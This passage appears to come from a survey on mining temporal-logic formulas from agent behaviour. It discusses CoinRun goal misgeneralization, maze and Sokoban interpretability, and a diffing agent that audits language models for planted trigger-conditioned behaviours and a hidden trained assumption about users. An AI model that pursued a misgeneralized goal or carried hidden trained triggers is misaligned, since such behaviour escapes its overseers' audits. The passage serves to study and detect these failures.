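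Moving the coin separates the two goals, but counting the runs that satisfy each formula still gives the wrong answer. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, testing their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. Touching the coin ends the run, so the agent can have reached the end in only about 41%, apart from levels where the coin lay there. F c holds more often than F e because the coin was often in the agent's way as it headed for the end.

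A baseline policy that picked at random among three rightward moves got the coin in 55.50% of levels, 3.63 percentage points below the trained agent. With so many levels, this gap is too large to be chance, and Armstrong and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the information gain of F c over this baseline is just 0.004 bits.

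A better formula describes what the agent does after passing the coin. If b means "the coin is behind the agent", G(b implies G b) means the agent never goes back for a coin it has passed. An agent whose goal was the coin would turn round, and Armstrong and colleagues trained one that does. Their company's algorithm produced two reward functions that fit the training levels, and a person could choose the right one by comparing two images. The teacher in Roy and Huang's work has a similar role when judging a distinguishing trace. Trained on the right reward, Armstrong and colleagues' agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

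More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins everywhere. Varied levels would help a miner too, because if 2% of levels had a random coin, a sample of 300 runs would include about six in which F c and F e could differ.

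The formula F e also leaves open whether the agent is seeking the end wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The internal evidence suggested instead that the agent was seeking the wall. The network's second output, the critic, estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and in 950 test images the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to it. Anyone who took the critic's estimate for the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

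### Redirecting an agent in a maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to find cheese in mazes, always with the cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes, looking at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Always predicting "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent's choice depended partly on the straight-line distance to the cheese, even when the walking distance was the same.

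A miner could have found something similar. Let n mean "the agent is where the routes separate, and the cheese is close". Then G(n implies F cheese) would describe the agent's behavior fairly well, with exceptions.

The researchers next looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that works like a map of the maze. In 11 channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. Two experiments tested whether the network uses them:

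- The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at the separating square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%.
- They set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

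No formula mined from ordinary runs could have predicted the second result. But editing the channels gave only partial control over the agent. The average probability per step of following the direct path to a chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a detour only 2.6% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The 11 channels also don't explain why the agent sometimes ignores cheese, which is the question the exceptions to the formula raise.

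### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Three studies examined the same type of recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off it later in the run and, if so, in which direction the next push would go. These facts are temporal formulas. If a means "the agent pushes a box off this square" and l means "it pushes a box off this square to the left", then:

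- (not a) U l means that the next push off the square goes left;
- G(not a) means that the agent will never push a box off the square again.

Researchers normally evaluate such formulas on a finished run. Before the agent made its moves, the probes predicted whether the formulas would hold, and they did much better than probes given only the board.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They edited the activations to mean "never" along the short route and to point towards the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits and after edits based on random probes.

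| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results were weaker on difficult standard levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the plan for a box changed its direction as intended in 49% of cases, but editing the plan for the agent's own movements worked in only 7%.

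A miner would probably have returned "every box eventually reaches a target", which is true of any competent player. But the 2024 study also found a habit that a formula could describe well. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. The researchers counted 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level.

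If r means "the agent is back on an earlier square and has touched no box since", then (not push) U r means that the agent paces before its first push. A comparison with random actions would probably hide this habit, because a random agent also keeps returning to the same squares. A better comparison would be runs in which the same network gets six extra steps of computation before it moves, since the extra steps removed about 75% of the early cycles.

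Pacing appears to give the network time to improve its plan. At the start of a cycle, the plan that the probes read from the network had an accuracy score (F1) of 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other runs. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 at other times. When the researchers replaced each cycle with an equal amount of computing time, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 more steps in at least 60% of levels.

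Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold parts of planned paths. They couldn't interpret 21 of the others. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

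The weights showed how the network extends paths square by square from the boxes and the targets, and retracts a path that meets an obstacle. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. A formula describing the agent's runs on small boards would not have suggested that change.

### Finite-state machines from a network's memory

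Researchers can also build a finite-state machine from a recurrent network's memory instead of from logs. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) extracts a Moore machine, in which each state has a fixed action and the next state depends on the current state and the latest observation. As *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) explains, the method trains small networks to compress the policy's memory and observations into codes made of −1, 0 and 1. Researchers insert these networks into the policy and can then retrain the result to imitate the original. Each distinct memory code becomes a state, and a standard algorithm reduces the machine to its smallest equivalent form.

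The 2018 study applied this to six Atari games, among other tasks, and could identify policies that made no significant use of memory. Given a model of the environment, a program could also check a formula such as G(p implies F d) on every path through the machine, including paths that don't appear in any log. The result would apply to the original network only to the extent that the machine behaves like that network.

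*Recurrent Neural Network Properties and their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques* (Vengertsev and Sherman, 2020) models a recurrent network as a labelled transition system, defines LTL properties for it, and investigates whether random sampling can check them. It verifies properties that are already stated, whereas a miner would have to discover them.

One can also start with an automaton and look for its states inside a network. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trained transformers on artificial languages defined by small automata, then used a classifier to predict the automaton's current state from the activations. For two languages, the transformer's predictions were perfect and the states were clearly separated in the activations. For a third, it was right on 98.3% of symbols but the states were mixed together, so its behaviour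 almost matched the automaton's even though it did not fully track the states.

The same test would work for a mined formula such as F(p and X F d). If a classifier can't use the robot's activations to distinguish the formula's three states ("no pickup yet", "a delivery is still missing" and "done"), the network probably produces the regularity without tracking those states.

### Formulas about internal events

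A labelling function could also read activations, so that formulas describe events inside the network. There appears to be no published method that mines temporal formulas over a policy's own activations, but several studies supply parts of one:

- Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define predicates by how close a network's encoding of an observation is to its encoding of a reference observation. They use the formulas to monitor what a robot perceives and don't mine them from its policy.
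- Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, infer rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the output has this property". The rules apply to networks without memory and contain no temporal operators.
- *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) records the activations of tool-using language models just before each action and converts them into features with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a long list of features of which few are active at once.

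These features could become propositions, for example by counting a feature as true when its value exceeds a threshold. The progression program of Alamdari and colleagues would then work unchanged, because it needs only a set of labels for each step.

Internal propositions could distinguish the robot that detects the shine of water from the one that has memorised a dry route. Let h mean "there is wet floor ahead" and i mean "a probe detects wet floor ahead from the activations". G(not w) is true of both robots, but G(h implies i) may be true only of the first. To link the Sokoban agent's pacing to its proposed cause, a miner could test whether (not push) U s holds, where s means "the plan that the probes read has stopped changing".

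A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, so any such formula must also be tested with an intervention. When the robot is at the edge of a puddle, the investigator could edit its activations so that i becomes false and see whether it drives in.

The number of candidate formulas is another problem. With 10,000 features, there are about 100 million response rules of the form G(a implies F b). If investigators pick one of these rules after seeing it hold in 300 runs without a violation, the union bound only limits its violation rate to at most 7.1%. They should therefore choose a few features before mining or test the rules on new runs.

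### Does access to the weights give better comparisons?

In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind tested how much one can learn about how two language models differ without looking inside them. The team's "diffing agent" is a language model that sends prompts to both models, compares their answers over at most ten rounds, and reports a difference only if it finds strong evidence. It found, for example, that Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly named the hero Elias Thorne when asked for a story about a brave member of some profession.

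The team also planted differences, such as a model that answers in French when the prompt has fewer than 30 words. The diffing agent was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. In one test it noticed that a model had changed its indentation of Python code, but not that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal. Written as a formula of the form G(trigger implies behaviour), its finding would have had the right behaviour but the wrong trigger. For subtle behaviours, the diffing agent nearly always did better than an agent that saw only one model, which supports the use of comparison sets in mining.

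It failed to detect that a version of Gemma-2-9b had been trained to assume the user is female. It did find several other differences, such as shorter answers with less formatting, and those the team spot-checked seemed to be true. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model, whose training had changed much else. That is a fair defence of the reported differences, but an auditor relying on them would still have missed the behaviour the model was trained to have.

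These experiments don't show whether access to the weights would have helped, because the team didn't run a white-box method on the same models. The team cites Dunlap and colleagues (2024) and Kempf and colleagues (2026) as evidence that black-box comparison can be competitive. A probe for the user's gender might have revealed the assumption even on prompts where it didn't affect the answer, but someone would first have had to think of testing for gender.

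### Is a formula only a summary?

A sceptic can object that a mined formula explains nothing. G(not w) summarises what the robot did, but it doesn't identify which features of the floor the robot responds to, so it gives no grounds for predicting what the robot will do when those features change. CoinRun shows how wrong such a prediction can be. On this view, mining only organises the logs for later analysis.

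A formula doesn't explain a behaviour, as the sceptic says, but it describes the behaviour precisely enough to test an explanation based on the network's internals. If the network paces to gain time, (not push) U r should become much less common when the network gets extra time. The drop of about 75% in early cycles supports this explanation, though the remaining cycles still need one. Similarly, a complete account of the maze network would predict when the agent goes to the cheese and when it goes to the corner, which the 11 channels don't do.

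A formula can also show that an account of a network's internals is wrong. If the CoinRun agent acted on its critic's estimates, the formula "it stays at the wall once it gets there" would hold. All 114 runs that reached the permeable wall violated it.

However, none of the CoinRun, maze or Sokoban studies used a miner. The researchers identified the behaviour themselves and then tested it or looked for its cause. A miner could have reported the pacing only if someone had already defined a proposition for returning to an earlier square.
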